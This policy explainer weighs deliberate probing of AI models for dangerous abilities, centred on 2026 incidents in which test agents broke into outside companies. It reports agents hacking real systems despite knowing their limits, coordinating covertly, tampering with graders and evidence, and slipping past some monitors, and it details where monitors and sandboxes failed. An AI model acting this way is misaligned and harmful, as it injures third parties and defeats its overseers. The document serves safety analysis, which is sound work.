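The law has changed less. In 2022 the US Justice Department said it would no longer prosecute good-faith security research, but HackerOne's chief legal officer, Ilona Cohen, told Johnson that the policy does not necessarily cover all AI research. For example, a test for racist answers may not count as looking for a security flaw. *What Ten State AI Bills Mean for Security Research* (Disclose.io, 2026) reviewed ten US state bills on advanced AI and found no safe harbour for security researchers who use AI in their work.

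A safe harbour would mainly help people test AI systems the public already uses. It would not give them access to a model without safeguards, so it would add much less risk than the tests that went wrong in July 2026.

### Bug bounties

A bug bounty pays outsiders for reporting flaws. Anthropic's *Model Safety Bug Bounty Program* offers up to $35,000 for a new universal jailbreak that extracts detailed answers to a set of harmful biology questions. Accepted applicants get free access to a copy of the latest model with its filters on. In July 2026, OpenAI made its *Bio Bug Bounty* (2026) a permanent private programme and doubled the top reward to $50,000.

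Payment gives people a reason to report a jailbreak instead of selling it. But both programmes select their participants and focus on biology, so they are little use to someone who happens to find a different danger. The companies also judge the results themselves, and a company that advertises how well its model resists attack has a reason to underrate a successful attack. Anthropic scores answers with an internal rubric and pays at its sole discretion, which leaves a researcher who disagrees with few options.

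Participants must also sign confidentiality agreements. Anthropic's covers jailbreaks even after the company has fixed them, unless it consents to publication, and OpenAI's covers all prompts and findings. Assessors who work inside these companies publish under separate agreements. Secrecy is easy to defend before a fix, but indefinite secrecy removes the deadline that makes coordinated disclosure work. Barton-Cooper and Gleave also say it is unclear whether a participant may warn another developer whose model has the same weakness.

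Under one proposal, agreements would keep harmful prompts and answers secret but let researchers describe their work in general terms after a fix or a reasonable delay. Researchers could also tell governments and other affected developers immediately. Such agreements would protect against attackers nearly as well, while doing much less to shield the company's reputation.

### Telling people harmed by a test

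People harmed by a test need to be told about it even when the public does not. A company unaware of a break-in cannot change its stolen passwords, repair its records or warn its customers. The first two organisations that Anthropic reached had not noticed the break-ins, so they might never have found out if Anthropic had not told them.

Anthropic sent its first notices three days after identifying the incidents. It was still trying to reach a third organisation when it published its account, but later said it had notified everyone affected. It also gave the public software registry's team information to help identify the malicious activity. Three days is fairly quick, but the delay before discovery mattered far more. Victims of the January incident could not have heard from Anthropic until August at the earliest, so a promise to notify people is of little use unless testers also check for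 damage.

AISI's agents had contacted real people through GitHub, a site where programmers share code, so AISI had to reach individuals as well as organisations. Before publishing its report, AISI told GitHub what the agents had done. The two worked together to warn the users involved and remove what the agents had left behind. GitHub could reach people whom AISI might have known only by username.

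Disclosing incidents quickly can make the disclosure less accurate. Anthropic later said it had made mistaken claims about what its models believed partly because it wanted to disclose the incidents quickly. Victims need to know which systems the model entered, when, and what it took or changed, but they don't need a theory of its behaviour. Testers can send victims those facts as soon as they have them and publish an explanation later.

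## What are the arguments for and against deliberate probing?

Critics of deliberate probing worry about people affected by tests they had not agreed to take part in, such as the volunteer whom AISI's agent tried to manipulate and the companies that other agents broke into. Defenders worry about the larger number of people who could suffer if a dangerous failure first appeared in ordinary use. Most critics would keep the tests but change how companies run them, so the dispute is largely about how much risk the information justifies and whether testers could get it more safely.

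### Someone will find the failure anyway

One argument for probing is that a weakness exists whether or not anyone tests for it, that attackers or ordinary users will eventually run into it, and that a developer who finds it first gains time to act. OpenAI uses this reasoning when it warns that many other models, including open-source ones, will soon match the ones that attacked Hugging Face, and that people may use them for deliberate attacks. *Don't Let 'Misaligned' and 'Rogue' Agents Obscure Corporate Accountability* (Nguyen, Meyer and colleagues, 2026) reports that OpenAI's researchers told the Black Hat security conference that defenders should put more effort into finding their own vulnerabilities than their adversaries do.

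There is good evidence that some failures appear without a test. OpenAI's agents first left messages for one another during training, weeks before the attack. In March 2026, developers affiliated with the Chinese company Alibaba found that one of their models had connected to an outside server without permission and tried to mine cryptocurrency, according to AFP's *When the sandbox isn’t safe* (2026). A ban on hacking tests would not have prevented either failure.

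It is less clear that customers would have run into attacks on strangers, since AISI found no clear indication of similar activity outside testing. Finding a problem early also helps only if the developer acts on it, and OpenAI's staff had noticed the agents' message board more than six weeks before the break-in at Hugging Face.

### Safeguards for unmeasured abilities

Before releasing a model, a developer has to decide how strong its safeguards should be. That depends on what the model can do, which the safeguards may conceal. Andrew Lohn of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology told AFP that testing "with lower guardrails" is important for knowing future capabilities ahead of time. OpenAI says it runs its hacking tests for the same reason.

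This is the most convincing argument for probing, and such measurements have affected releases. For example, Anthropic restricted access to Claude Mythos Preview. But the argument justifies only removing the filters, not leaving a test unmonitored or connecting it to strangers' computers. Lohn also wants developers to treat test environments like laboratories that contain dangerous germs.

The argument is also weaker for a model that nobody plans to sell. OpenAI never planned to release the research model behind most of the Hugging Face attack, so the company did not need to know what safeguards that model's customers would require. Testing the model could still help OpenAI prepare for later products, but that is a less urgent reason to take the risk.

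### A failure under observation

After its agents attacked outsiders, AISI defended the test by calling the attacks "precisely the kind of behaviour AISI exists to uncover". It argued that a controlled evaluation lets people understand and address such behaviour before developers widely deploy more capable models. The defence assumes that the failure would otherwise have appeared later, that testers could observe and limit it, and that it would have done more harm in deployment.

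The last assumption is plausible. Booth (2026) notes in *How OpenAI Lost Control of an AI Model* that the immediate consequences at Hugging Face were limited, but that similar behaviour inside a hospital or power grid could have been much worse. The second assumption is doubtful, because AISI was not watching its agents as they ran.

It is hard to know whether the failure would have appeared later. OpenAI's experiments with its normal product set-up suggest that customers would seldom see such attacks. But a product runs far more often than a test. If an agent without safeguards attacks outsiders in 5% of difficult hacking tasks, and safeguards make this a hundred times rarer, a million such tasks would still produce about 500 attacks.

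A related argument is that a limited accident can persuade people to act before a worse one, as OpenAI implied when it described its incident as a "warning shot". In response, the company paused reinforcement learning on the latest models it meant to release and moved staff to security and alignment. In late August it was still holding back its largest planned training run. These are real benefits, but they came from an accident, and nobody can justify running a test by pointing to what people would learn if it went wrong. OpenAI could have looked for the same behaviour in a simulation, as AISI later did, although a model that recognises a simulation may behave differently in it.

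### Harm to people who never agreed

Klonick (2026) objects in *The AI That Hacked Its Way Out* that OpenAI exposed a third party to real harm with no outside oversight and no clear liability. *Did OpenAI underplay or overstate 'unprecedented cyber incident'?* (Combs, 2026) reports that Hamza Chaudhry of the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns for AI regulation, compared the incident to a chemical spill. If a company's product ate through its container and reached the neighbours, he said, people would demand accountability rather than admire the chemistry.

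A defender of the test could reply that outsiders benefit from safer AI, and that a tester cannot ask everyone on the internet for permission. Hugging Face's chief executive thanked OpenAI after the attack, but that is not the same as consenting beforehand, and Hugging Face could not consent for the other people whose accounts and systems the agents used.

Other industries also endanger people who cannot all give consent. Toner (2026), a former member of OpenAI's board, points in *Helen Toner: the Hugging Face hack was just a matter of time* to biological laboratories, banks and chemical plants, which all have outside oversight of their internal operations. She wrote in July that no existing policy on frontier AI would have required anyone to tell even the government about the Hugging Face hack.

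This is a strong objection to any test from which an agent could reach the outside world, but it hardly applies to written questions or fully simulated networks, which make up much of AI testing.

### Conditions no customer would meet

AISI says its July set-up did not reflect how developers offer these models to the public, and that nobody could buy them in that configuration. O'Brien (2026) goes further in *Have we crossed the AI Rubicon?*, attributing the recent breakouts to flawed evaluations rather than rogue models.

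Unusual test conditions make it hard to estimate how often a product will misbehave. They matter less when a tester wants to know what a model can do, because a criminal may also be using the model without its safeguards.

Toner points out that companies also use their most advanced models extensively in-house before releasing them. A company's own agents may therefore work with fewer protections than the public gets, and close to valuable systems. A test under those conditions is realistic for the company, even if no customer will ever encounter them.

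### Bad tests or bad models?

Many security experts blame OpenAI's test more than its models. Dan Guido of the security company Trail of Bits called the incident "a containment failure with the safeties turned off". Cris Thomas of Semgrep, another security company, responded to OpenAI's account by saying that people had designed the experiment, lowered the guardrails and decided to keep it running after warning signs appeared.

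Nguyen and colleagues make this argument most fully. In their view, a model's output is simply the result of human decisions, so investigators should start with what managers decided. They warn that asking why the model misbehaved could help OpenAI present the attack as unforeseeable. They also see no evidence that the agents were uncontrollable.

Jeffrey Ladish, who directs the AI testing group Palisade Research, draws the opposite lesson. He told AFP that the models understood OpenAI did not want them to hack another company, but "they did it anyway".

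The two views are less opposed than they sound, because a company can be fully responsible for an attack even if its model was unusually prone to attacking. When Anthropic recreated its own incidents, it found that some models were much more prone to this than others. Investigators have to examine the models to find such differences, and managers' decisions to find the warnings that managers overlooked.

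The record shows that OpenAI meant the agents to work alone. *Hugging Face and the pitfalls of AI narratives* (Higgins, 2026) contradicts this in its case against the test, saying that the agents were coordinating with one another as instructed. Higgins is right, however, that METR's investigation did not cover how well OpenAI's safeguards worked. Outsiders therefore know more about the agents' reasoning than about the quality of the safeguards, which makes it difficult to divide the blame precisely.

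Whether the set-up or the models were mainly at fault matters less for future testing than the debate suggests, because better containment makes sense either way. If it was mainly the set-up, developers can keep probing and build better test environments. If it was mainly the models, probing is more necessary but also more dangerous.

### Suspicions of publicity

An AI company that announces an alarming test result also advertises its model's capability. Out-Law's *UK security body confirms ‘unprompted’ cyber attacks by AI agents* notes that some commentators wondered whether the July incidents were a stunt to show off the developers' new tools.

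OpenAI is very unlikely to have staged the attack as a publicity stunt. Hugging Face discovered it and went to the police before learning who was responsible. Platformer's *A big week for AI denialism* calls the stunt theory "ridiculous", partly because OpenAI took days to notice what its models had done. The attack also led to inquiries by a US Senate subcommittee, the Federal Trade Commission and several state attorneys general, which OpenAI would probably not have risked for publicity. AISI, which has no models to sell, reported similar behaviour the same summer.

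The better-supported charge is that OpenAI turned a real failure into good publicity. Timnit Gebru, founder of the Distributed AI Research Institute, called the announcement "a masterclass in branding and marketing" that played down what OpenAI had done. Marcus Hutchins, a security researcher, told Straight Arrow for *Publicity stunt or Mea Culpa?* that it was "a PR announcement first and a mea culpa second".

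Klonick, a law professor, also rejects the idea that OpenAI staged the attack, but uses the historian Lee Vinsel's term "criti-hype" for criticism that accepts an industry's grandest claims about itself. Klonick argues that OpenAI, by describing the models as powerful enough to escape, drew attention away from its own weak controls and towards the wrong remedies, such as a legally required kill switch. This is a good reason to be wary of a company's account of its own test, but not to dismiss the evidence, since outside investigators examined the agents' transcripts and OpenAI published details that embarrassed it.

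### Faster progress and false comfort

Some people in AI safety worry that probing helps developers build more dangerous models. To find the limits of a model's abilities, testers create hard tasks, automatic scoring and better ways to draw out those abilities, all of which could also help a developer train a stronger model. Publishing a test can also help agents cheat on it, as OpenAI's agents tried to do after reading the paper on ExploitGym.

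Testing probably has little effect on progress at a leading company, which already spends heavily on improving its models at the same tasks. The effect could be larger if a tester publishes a new method that weaker developers had not found. This is more a reason to be careful about what to publish than a reason not to test.

Probing can also give people false reassurance. By July 2026 the White House was in effect requiring leading companies to test models before release. Toner argues that focusing on release dates leaves out what these companies do with unreleased models. A rule about testing before release would not have covered the model involved in the attack on Hugging Face, because OpenAI never planned to release it. Toner proposes more testing, with regular checks on the best models a company uses internally, so the objection is mainly to treating a passed test as proof of safety.

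### Testing instead of slowing down

Some people think companies should stop building ever more capable AI, and that better tests are not enough. After the Hugging Face attack, Andrea Miotti of ControlAI, a nonprofit that campaigns against superintelligent AI, renewed calls for an international ban on developing it. On this view, repeated testing can make a company look careful while it keeps developing AI at the same speed.

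Some evidence for this comes from Marcus (2026), *OpenAI was warned, months before the Hugging Face incident*, which quotes a *New York Times* report that two OpenAI employees had emailed executives, worried about poor monitoring during tests of the newest models. The executives replied that the tests needed to move as quickly as possible so that the models could come out on time. If that account is right, OpenAI was treating the tests as a step toward release when they should have been a possible reason to delay it.

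But testing can also slow a company down, as Anthropic's limited release of Mythos Preview showed. OpenAI's training pause is weaker evidence, because it followed an accident and the company also cited the abilities of its upcoming Astra model. A company could answer much of this objection by stating before a test which results would delay a release, and then keeping its word. That would not satisfy someone who thinks the next model is too dangerous to build at all.

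### The comparison with gain-of-function research

Lohn's comparison with germ laboratories recalls an older dispute over gain-of-function research, in which scientists give an organism new or stronger abilities. In 2011, two research teams announced that they had altered a deadly bird flu so that it could spread through the air between ferrets. Supporters said this would help people recognise dangerous mutations in nature and prepare vaccines. Critics said an accident could start the kind of pandemic the scientists were trying to prevent.

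US policy has changed several times since:

- **October 2014:** After safety lapses at government laboratories, the White House paused new federal funding for experiments expected to make influenza, SARS or MERS viruses more dangerous or easier to spread. It also asked researchers to stop such work voluntarily.
- **December 2017:** The government ended the pause and introduced a special review for work that could create a more dangerous pandemic virus. Reviewers had to consider whether the benefits justified the risks and whether a safer method could answer the same question equally well.
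- **May 2024:** The White House issued a broader policy, due to take effect a year later, which gave researchers and their institutions more responsibility for identifying risky work.
- **May 2025:** The day before that policy was due to take effect, President Trump ordered a replacement. He ended federal funding for dangerous gain-of-function research in countries such as China and Iran, and suspended it elsewhere until the new policy was ready.

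The comparison holds in one important way, because in both fields an accident during research can cause the harm the research is meant to prevent. The H1N1 influenza that reappeared in 1977 closely resembled strains from the 1950s, and many scientists suspect it came from a laboratory or a vaccine trial. In 2026, AI agents being tested on whether they could break into computer systems broke into real ones. The 2017 question about safer methods also applies well to AI, since a simulation can sometimes replace a test on the open internet.

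The comparison also fails because cancelling a gain-of-function experiment can prevent a dangerous virus from being created, whereas cancelling a test of an AI model leaves the developer with the same model and less knowledge of it than it would have had. Research models that a developer deliberately trains to misbehave are closer to the virus case, because the experiment itself creates the danger.

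An escaped virus also spreads from person to person, and nobody can switch it off, whereas AISI could stop its agents. AI testing would lose some of that advantage if a model copied itself to computers outside its developer's control.

Governments have also regulated the two fields by different means. The 2014 pause worked mainly through federal grants, but AI companies pay for most of their own tests, so a similar pause would barely affect them. Even in biology, funding rules didn't cover research without federal money, and the 2025 order also called for a strategy to cover it.

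### A rule for weighing a test

A simple calculation can bring these arguments together. A test is worth running if

P(finding) × P(timely fix) × harm averted > P(accident) × accident harm + P(misuse) × misuse harm

The left side is the expected benefit. It includes the chance of a timely fix because a finding prevents harm only if someone acts on it. On the right side, an accident means harm during the test, and misuse means someone exploits the findings or steals the model.

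Here is an invented example, with harm in arbitrary units. A test has a 20% chance of finding a serious failure, the developer has a 50% chance of fixing it in time, and the fix would avert 100 units of harm. There is a 1% chance of an accident that does 500 units of harm and a 2% chance of misuse that does 100. The benefit is 10 and the cost is 7, so the test is worth running. The other rows change some of the numbers:

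| Invented case | Expected benefit | Expected cost | Run the test? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original test | 0.2 × 0.5 × 100 = 10 | 0.01 × 500 + 0.02 × 100 = 7 | Yes |
| Accident chance doubles | 0.2 × 0.5 × 100 = 10 | 0.02 × 500 + 0.02 × 100 = 12 | No |
| Chance of a timely fix halves | 0.2 × 0.25 × 100 = 5 | 0.01 × 500 + 0.02 × 100 = 7 | No |
| Simulation replaces live systems | 0.15 × 0.5 × 100 = 7.5 | 0.001 × 500 + 0.02 × 100 = 2.5 | Yes |

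The simulation is less likely to find the failure, but it has a net benefit of 5 units, compared with 3 for the original test. A developer should therefore compare a risky test with safer ways of learning the same thing, as well as with doing nothing.

Whether a test is worthwhile can depend on differences in risk that are too small to measure. The original test stops being worthwhile once the chance of an accident exceeds 1.6%. To be 95% confident that the chance is lower than that, a developer would need about 190 similar tests without an accident. The chance may also rise as models become more capable, so an old estimate can be dangerously out of date, as AISI's was in July.

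The rule leaves out some harms and benefits. A test that finds no failures may give people false reassurance, while a published finding may help other developers. A small chance of catastrophe can also have little effect on an average, even when no later benefit could make up for the catastrophe.

Above all, the rule adds everyone's gains and losses together regardless of who bears them. Suppose outsiders would suffer 90% of the accident harm in the original example, and the developer counts only its own share, 50 units, but counts the full benefit. If the accident chance doubles to 2%, the developer calculates a cost of 0.02 × 50 + 0.02 × 100 = 3 against a benefit of 10 and goes ahead, even though the full cost is 12. Liability for damage to outsiders would make the developer count more of that cost, but even if it counted all of it, the people at risk might not have agreed to bear the risk.

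## How should a risky test be designed, contained and stopped?

Careful design can lower both the chance of an accident and the harm it does. After the summer of 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic and AISI all changed how they run dangerous tests, and their changes cover most stages of a test. Suppose a tester wants to know whether an unreleased model can break into a company's network. The tester builds a simulated network and plans 500 runs, some lasting more than a day.

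### Deciding what to switch off

The tester has to turn off the filter that blocks hacking, because it would otherwise end the test almost immediately. When Anthropic ran the filters from three of its released models over the transcripts of its incidents, all three triggered within the first 7,000 tokens, probably because the instructions described a hacking exercise.

That reason does not apply to every safeguard. Safeguards that only enforce the boundary of the test can usually stay on. An agent can still attack the simulated system if it is told to leave other companies' systems alone, or if a second model reviews only its actions outside the test. OpenAI left out protections like these in July, along with its filters. Anthropic now runs a live monitor during its hacking tests that looks for attempts to leave the test environment, so the model can still hack its assigned target. A tester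 should justify removing each safeguard by saying which measurement that safeguard would spoil.

Internet access needs its own justification, based on what the agent would do with it. If the agent only needs to download tools, the tester can put copies inside the sandbox. AISI had allowed access because a human attacker would have it, but that reason applies to almost any hacking test. OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* bars high-risk work from reaching the internet directly or through other systems, and offers a restricted web service to tasks that need one.

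Anthropic asks outside testers to run hacking tests offline by default, connected only to the model. If a test of an unreleased model needs the internet, Anthropic first works out with the tester whether they can reliably detect and halt a run that goes out of bounds. AISI has tightened its internet controls too. It also reassessed the design of its tests, with support from the National Cyber Security Centre, the government's cybersecurity agency.

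### Setting a task the agent can finish or abandon

Anthropic wants every prompt to state which systems the model may attack, what it may do to them and which networks are off limits. It also wants testers to phrase these limits as instructions. An instruction such as "You should not access the internet" still applies if someone has misconfigured the sandbox. If the prompt says "You do not have internet access" instead, an agent that gets online through that mistake has a reason to doubt that anything it finds there is real.

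Clear limits are weak protection on their own, since OpenAI's agents understood their limits and looked for ways around them. Reminders of the scope lost much of their effect on Mythos 5 within three steps, so a tester may have to repeat the limits during a long run.

The tester also has to confirm that the task has a legitimate solution, because agents that cannot reach their target often look for another way to finish. Past results are a poor guide, because a model that passed may have cheated and a task that no model has solved may just be hard. Testers need hard tasks to see whether a new model has improved. The safest check is for a person to work through the intended solution in the finished test environment. This takes time, but broken tasks are common. When Anthropic froze changes to its training tasks for about a month in April 2026, it flagged more than 10% of them for faults such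 as misconfigurations and openings for cheating.

A task can also become impossible after the run has started. In Anthropic's January incident, Claude Opus 4.6 accidentally made its own target unreachable. It recognised this and tried to end the task with the command for doing so, but the command failed because Anthropic had misconfigured its testing software. The model tried to give up seven more times during the run, and also broke into outside systems. A check before the start would have found the task solvable. A working exit, which the tester should try out in advance, could have helped, as could an alert to a person whenever an agent asks to stop.

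OpenAI is expanding its training to reward models for reporting a broken task, asking for clarification or stopping safely. But a model that can stop early may give up on a task it could have solved, which makes it appear less capable than it is. Testers can limit this problem by counting early exits separately and rerunning those where the task turns out to be sound.

### Checking the sandbox

Before a hacking test, Anthropic asks its partners to have the model under test look for weaknesses in the sandbox and then try to get out. People supervise closely, with the internet disconnected and ideally a second sandbox around the first. The model has to stop and report if it succeeds. Such a capable attacker is used because a test may involve thousands of runs, each of which gives the model another chance to find a weakness. The method relies on the model reporting honestly, so it would be sensible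 to have a different model check the sandbox too.

AISI has also used advanced models to check its research platform for misconfigurations, an exercise it described on 7 July, three weeks before its own incident. The check could not have prevented the incident, because AISI had connected the agents to the internet on purpose.

Checks also go out of date. OpenAI had tested its sandbox before July, but agents still found weaknesses nobody knew about. The company warns that new gaps can appear when staff make several harmless-looking changes over days or weeks, so it is building tools to test its defences regularly. Anthropic wants testers to verify the sandbox's configuration before every evaluation.

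The first full runs should use a weaker model. It can expose broken tasks, faulty prompts and open connections, and it is less able to do harm if something goes wrong. Anthropic's rules for partners do not include this step, but OpenAI has done something similar in training. In August, it held back its largest run while it tried its safeguards on smaller ones.

A test that ran without incident on a weaker model may still be unsafe with a stronger one. If AISI had first tried its July exercise on only the five models that did nothing wrong, the set-up would have seemed safe. Testers therefore have to decide again whether to go ahead for each more capable model.

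### Independent layers

OpenAI relied too heavily on one protection in July. It now requires two separate layers of network isolation for high-risk tests, one around the sandbox and one around the wider group of computers.

Two layers help much more if they fail for different reasons. Suppose each fails in 1% of runs. If the failures are unrelated, both fail together in 0.01 × 0.01 = 0.0001 of runs, or one in 10,000. Over 500 runs, the chance that an agent gets through at least once is

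1 − (1 − 0.0001)⁵⁰⁰ ≈ 5%

Now suppose the same administrator account controls both layers, and an agent gains control of it in one run out of 500. The chance of at least one breach becomes

1 − (1 − 0.002)⁵⁰⁰ ≈ 63%

Each layer still fails in only 1% of runs, so testing the layers one at a time would not reveal the problem. OpenAI's report therefore calls for overlapping, independent protections and for controls that stop a compromised service from loosening its own restrictions.

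The records of a run need protection as well. Some of OpenAI's agents tried to alter or erase evidence of how they had obtained their answers, mostly to fool the automatic grader. OpenAI found no case where this changed the logs that its graders and monitors relied on. If it had, investigators would have had much less evidence to examine.

### Alarms and the power to stop

All three organisations now monitor risky tests while they run. Anthropic asks its partners to watch the model's reasoning, actions and network traffic, using a monitor given the scope of the exercise. If the agent goes outside that scope, the monitor should end the run and alert a person. OpenAI requires monitoring of written reasoning whenever it tests or trains a model at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol with tools.

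OpenAI also aims to notify staff within 30 minutes of detecting worrying activity, and it pages someone at any hour for the most severe alerts. If the people paged cannot show within 30 minutes that a severe alert is false, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity, even if they are still unsure whether the alert is real. The staff who traced the alert of 27 June to a message board could not have called it false, so under this rule they would have had to pause the run if OpenAI had classed the alert as severe.

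Together, the two limits allow up to an hour. That would have been fast enough to interrupt the attack on Hugging Face, where agents spent most of 13 hours extending their access. It would have been too slow for the malicious package Mythos 5 published, which 15 systems installed in about an hour. Actions like that must be blocked before they take effect. Anthropic's live monitor does this and then ends the task. OpenAI is working towards automatic shutdown for severe problems, including when nobody responds to an alert.

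Frequent false alarms can undermine all of this. Over the 141,006 runs in Anthropic's first review, a monitor that wrongly flagged only 1% of the harmless ones would have produced about 1,400 false alarms alongside six real ones, and people who see that many soon start dismissing them. In Anthropic's training, reviewers similarly dismissed some correct warnings about flawed training tasks as false alarms, which left those tasks in use for longer. Limiting the 30-minute rule to severe alerts makes it easier to follow, but much then depends on how OpenAI defines "severe".

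A risky test also needs someone who is willing to stop it. In its plan, OpenAI promises clearer rules about who can stop a run and who can approve restarting it, and the staff it pages can end an experiment themselves. For the test in the example, the tester should name the person who can stop it before the first run, along with a deputy for nights and weekends. Neither should be responsible for releasing the model on time, which was the priority of OpenAI's executives in the exchange Marcus quotes.

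A decision to stop can be hard to carry out. By 23 July, OpenAI's staff had reported that all work using the family of research models behind the attack had been shut down. They then found another version of the model in light use and shut it down on 29 July. OpenAI is now developing tools to let responders find and halt tests across the company. A smaller tester can get much of the same benefit from an up-to-date list of every copy of the model and where each one is running.

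### Review and restart

After a run, the tester should save the records before repairing anything, because repairs can erase them, as OpenAI's did in early July with the agents' messages. Someone then has to review the transcripts, including those of runs that seemed to go well. AISI found cheating in all of its hacking evaluations, so a good score doesn't rule out bad behaviour.

Reviewing a sample takes less work but is likely to miss rare events. If one of the 500 runs went badly wrong, a random sample of 50 would have a 10% chance of including it. Before July, Anthropic generally ran automatic reviews on samples. It has since checked its recent internal tests more widely and found several sandbox misconfigurations that models had used, though none led to a compromise of outside systems. These near misses are useful because they show where a later test could fail. AISI has released a free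 tool, Transect, that helps testers follow what an agent did and check their interpretation against the transcript.

OpenAI's restart in July is the best argument for a strict rule, because agents were back on the internet within about a day. The repairs had dealt with the agents' earlier route to the internet, but nobody had worked out why so many agents were looking for a route.

OpenAI now decides on each type of work separately and sets conditions on its network access, instructions and monitoring. In August, ExploitGym was still switched off, and OpenAI had not automatically cleared less risky hacking tests. Anthropic has resumed most of its training but is keeping some high-risk environments paused until people review them. AISI restarted most of its evaluations after finishing what it called the first phase of its security work. A tester could also make it a condition to recreate the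 original failure in a simulation and confirm that the new alarm goes off and someone responds in time.

### Checks on contractors

Anthropic's four incidents all took place in one contractor's exercises. In April, Anthropic had started a large effort to improve its security and moved about 150 product engineers onto security, reliability and privacy work. Anthropic says that effort overlooked evaluations, especially outside ones.

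The developer can insist on precautions because it decides who gets a model without filters. Anthropic has asked every organisation that tests its unreleased models with reduced hacking safeguards to commit to its rules on isolation, scope, solvable tasks and live monitoring, and says it follows them too. But a promise to check the sandbox doesn't show that anyone did, so for the test in the example, the developer could ask to see the results of the check before handing over the model, and could repeat the check itself.

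### Would the precautions have worked?

OpenAI has three pieces of evidence that they would. Attacks fell more than a hundredfold under its product set-up, and its current monitoring would add an estimated day of warning. An automatic reviewer from its products would also have flagged most of the dangerous actions in each of the July runs that OpenAI tested.

OpenAI describes the first two results as preliminary. It also says the change "can" achieve the hundredfold figure, so the usual effect may be smaller. OpenAI changed the instructions and the software together, so the result does not show which mattered. It also does not show whether the models became worse at the hacking the test was meant to measure.

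Anthropic tested four kinds of protection on the transcripts of its three main incidents. One was auto mode, a feature of its programming tool Claude Code, which blocks actions that could be harmful or that the user probably did not want. Another was an offline monitor, which reviews transcripts afterwards.

| Protection | Mythos 5 | Opus 4.7 | Internal research model |
|---|---|---|---|
| New live monitor | Caught | Caught | Caught |
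| Product hacking filters | Blocked | Blocked | Blocked |
| Auto mode | Blocked 66% of actions | Blocked 55% of actions | Blocked 7% of actions |
| Offline monitor | Missed, flagging about 1% of actions | Caught, flagging about 50% of actions | Caught |

In the table, the offline monitor caught the research model, on which auto mode did badly, but missed Mythos 5, which auto mode repeatedly blocked. This is good evidence for using several monitors that work differently. The offline monitor's miss is still serious, and Anthropic is now running an additional monitor for incidents like these while it improves the offline one.

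In a small number of reruns, Opus 4.7 generally stopped attacking the real company after being blocked, but Mythos 5 often tried something similar and was blocked again. A monitor that ends the run is therefore safer than one that only blocks a single action.

The product filters caught every incident, but they would also have blocked an agent that was hacking only its assigned target. Their perfect score therefore doesn't show that they can distinguish unauthorized hacking from the assigned task. Anthropic does not use these filters or auto mode in hacking tests because both raise too many flags.

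In all of these tests, the companies checked their monitors in hindsight against their own incidents. Anthropic built its live monitor after the first three incidents came to light, and OpenAI used what it learned from the attack to improve its monitors' detection of that kind of behaviour. The results show that the companies are probably prepared for a repeat of July, but they are much weaker evidence about a failure that nobody has seen yet. A fairer trial would use incidents that the monitors' designers had not studied, chosen by someone outside the company. Results may also get worse with newer models, since AISI found in December that several of the properties that make AI systems possible to monitor are weakening.

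### What containment costs in realism

A tester learns less from a sealed test about what a model could do in the outside world. A human attacker can look up a software flaw or download a new tool halfway through an attack, so a model that has to work offline may appear less dangerous than it is. The tester can reduce this loss by testing skill and inclination separately. A closed network is usually enough to measure skill, and a simulation can show what the model is inclined to do. Only the questions these tests leave unanswered could justify a live connection. AISI took this approach with GPT-6 Astra in September, though the model usually recognised that its results were fabricated.

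Some precautions remove the conditions testers need to study. If every task has a solution and every prompt states its limits, the test shows how a model behaves when people have prepared carefully, but customers will often give it vague instructions and impossible tasks. Testers therefore need badly designed tasks, but they can keep them in simulations, where the model has nothing real to attack. Anthropic has done this by including in its pre-release tests a misconfigured hacking exercise that has no permitted solution.

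An agent in a sandbox can also learn more about its surroundings than the designers expect. In April 2026, AISI ran the open-source agent OpenClaw in a sandbox on its research platform and tried to hide the agent's location from it. The agent still identified AISI by name, inferred who was operating it and worked out a timeline of some of the institute's research. It did not escape, but an agent that knows it is at AISI has good reason to suspect it is being tested.

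Tighter containment has not ended demanding tests. Kovacs (2026), in *UK's Hardest AI Hacking Test Doesn't Survive Its First Round*, reports that OpenAI's GPT-6 and GPT-6.2 Astra beat the hardest cyber range AISI had built.

### Who can afford it

The precautions have delayed work even at large organisations. Nolan (2026) reports that Anthropic paused training of unreleased models for several weeks and that OpenAI paused some of its training for two weeks. OpenAI says its security work has caused significant costs and delays. AISI stopped its riskiest hacking tests for about two months while several of its teams worked on security.

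A small evaluator could not do some of this. A week has 168 hours, so keeping one person on call at all times takes more than four people working 40 hours each, before allowing for holidays or illness. That could be most of the technical staff of a small nonprofit. A group that runs one dangerous test a year needs nearly the same sandbox, monitor and rota as a company that runs one every day.

A small group can reduce the burden by running tests only when someone is there to watch, although Anthropic's incidents involved runs of 10 to 34 hours, too long for a working day. It can also do fewer runs, and AISI offers a free tool that stops a test once the results are precise enough. It could also use the developer's computers and monitoring staff, but it would then depend on the company it was assessing.

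Many tests do not need the full set of precautions. Anthropic's rules cover hacking evaluations of models with reduced safeguards and do not apply to people testing a product with its filters on. A group that studies flattery or bad medical advice can continue its work with few changes.

Common methods would also save each evaluator from inventing its own. AISI's *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026) proposes developing them with industry and other governments, as a possible basis for formal standards. AISI is not trying to make them compulsory, so careless evaluators could ignore them.

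## Who should oversee the testers, and with what powers?

OpenAI, Anthropic and AISI wrote most of their new precautions themselves, and each could relax them when a deadline approaches. An outside observer could check whether they follow their own rules. In October and November 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI began giving outside evaluators access to their offices and systems similar to that of staff. These embedded evaluators can see much more than outsiders could before, but neither company has announced that the evaluators can stop a test.

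### What an observer needs

To oversee a dangerous test, an observer needs access, time, expertise, financial independence, freedom to publish, and some way to get the test stopped.

Outside evaluators have mostly tested nearly finished models remotely. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that such testing could not have caught the Hugging Face attack, because the trouble began much earlier in development. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) argues that an observer should see a developer's systems, staff and records, and check each against the others. For example, a written policy may require staff to investigate every alarm, but only the staff can explain why they let a run continue.

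A small trial supports this. In March 2026, one METR employee spent three weeks at Anthropic attacking part of the system that monitors the company's own agents. The employee found several weaknesses that Anthropic had not known about, and METR said some would have been "highly non-obvious" to anyone unfamiliar with Anthropic's infrastructure. Anthropic fixed one of them in less than a day. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* includes the results. Google, Meta and OpenAI also gave METR access to their most capable internal models for the report.

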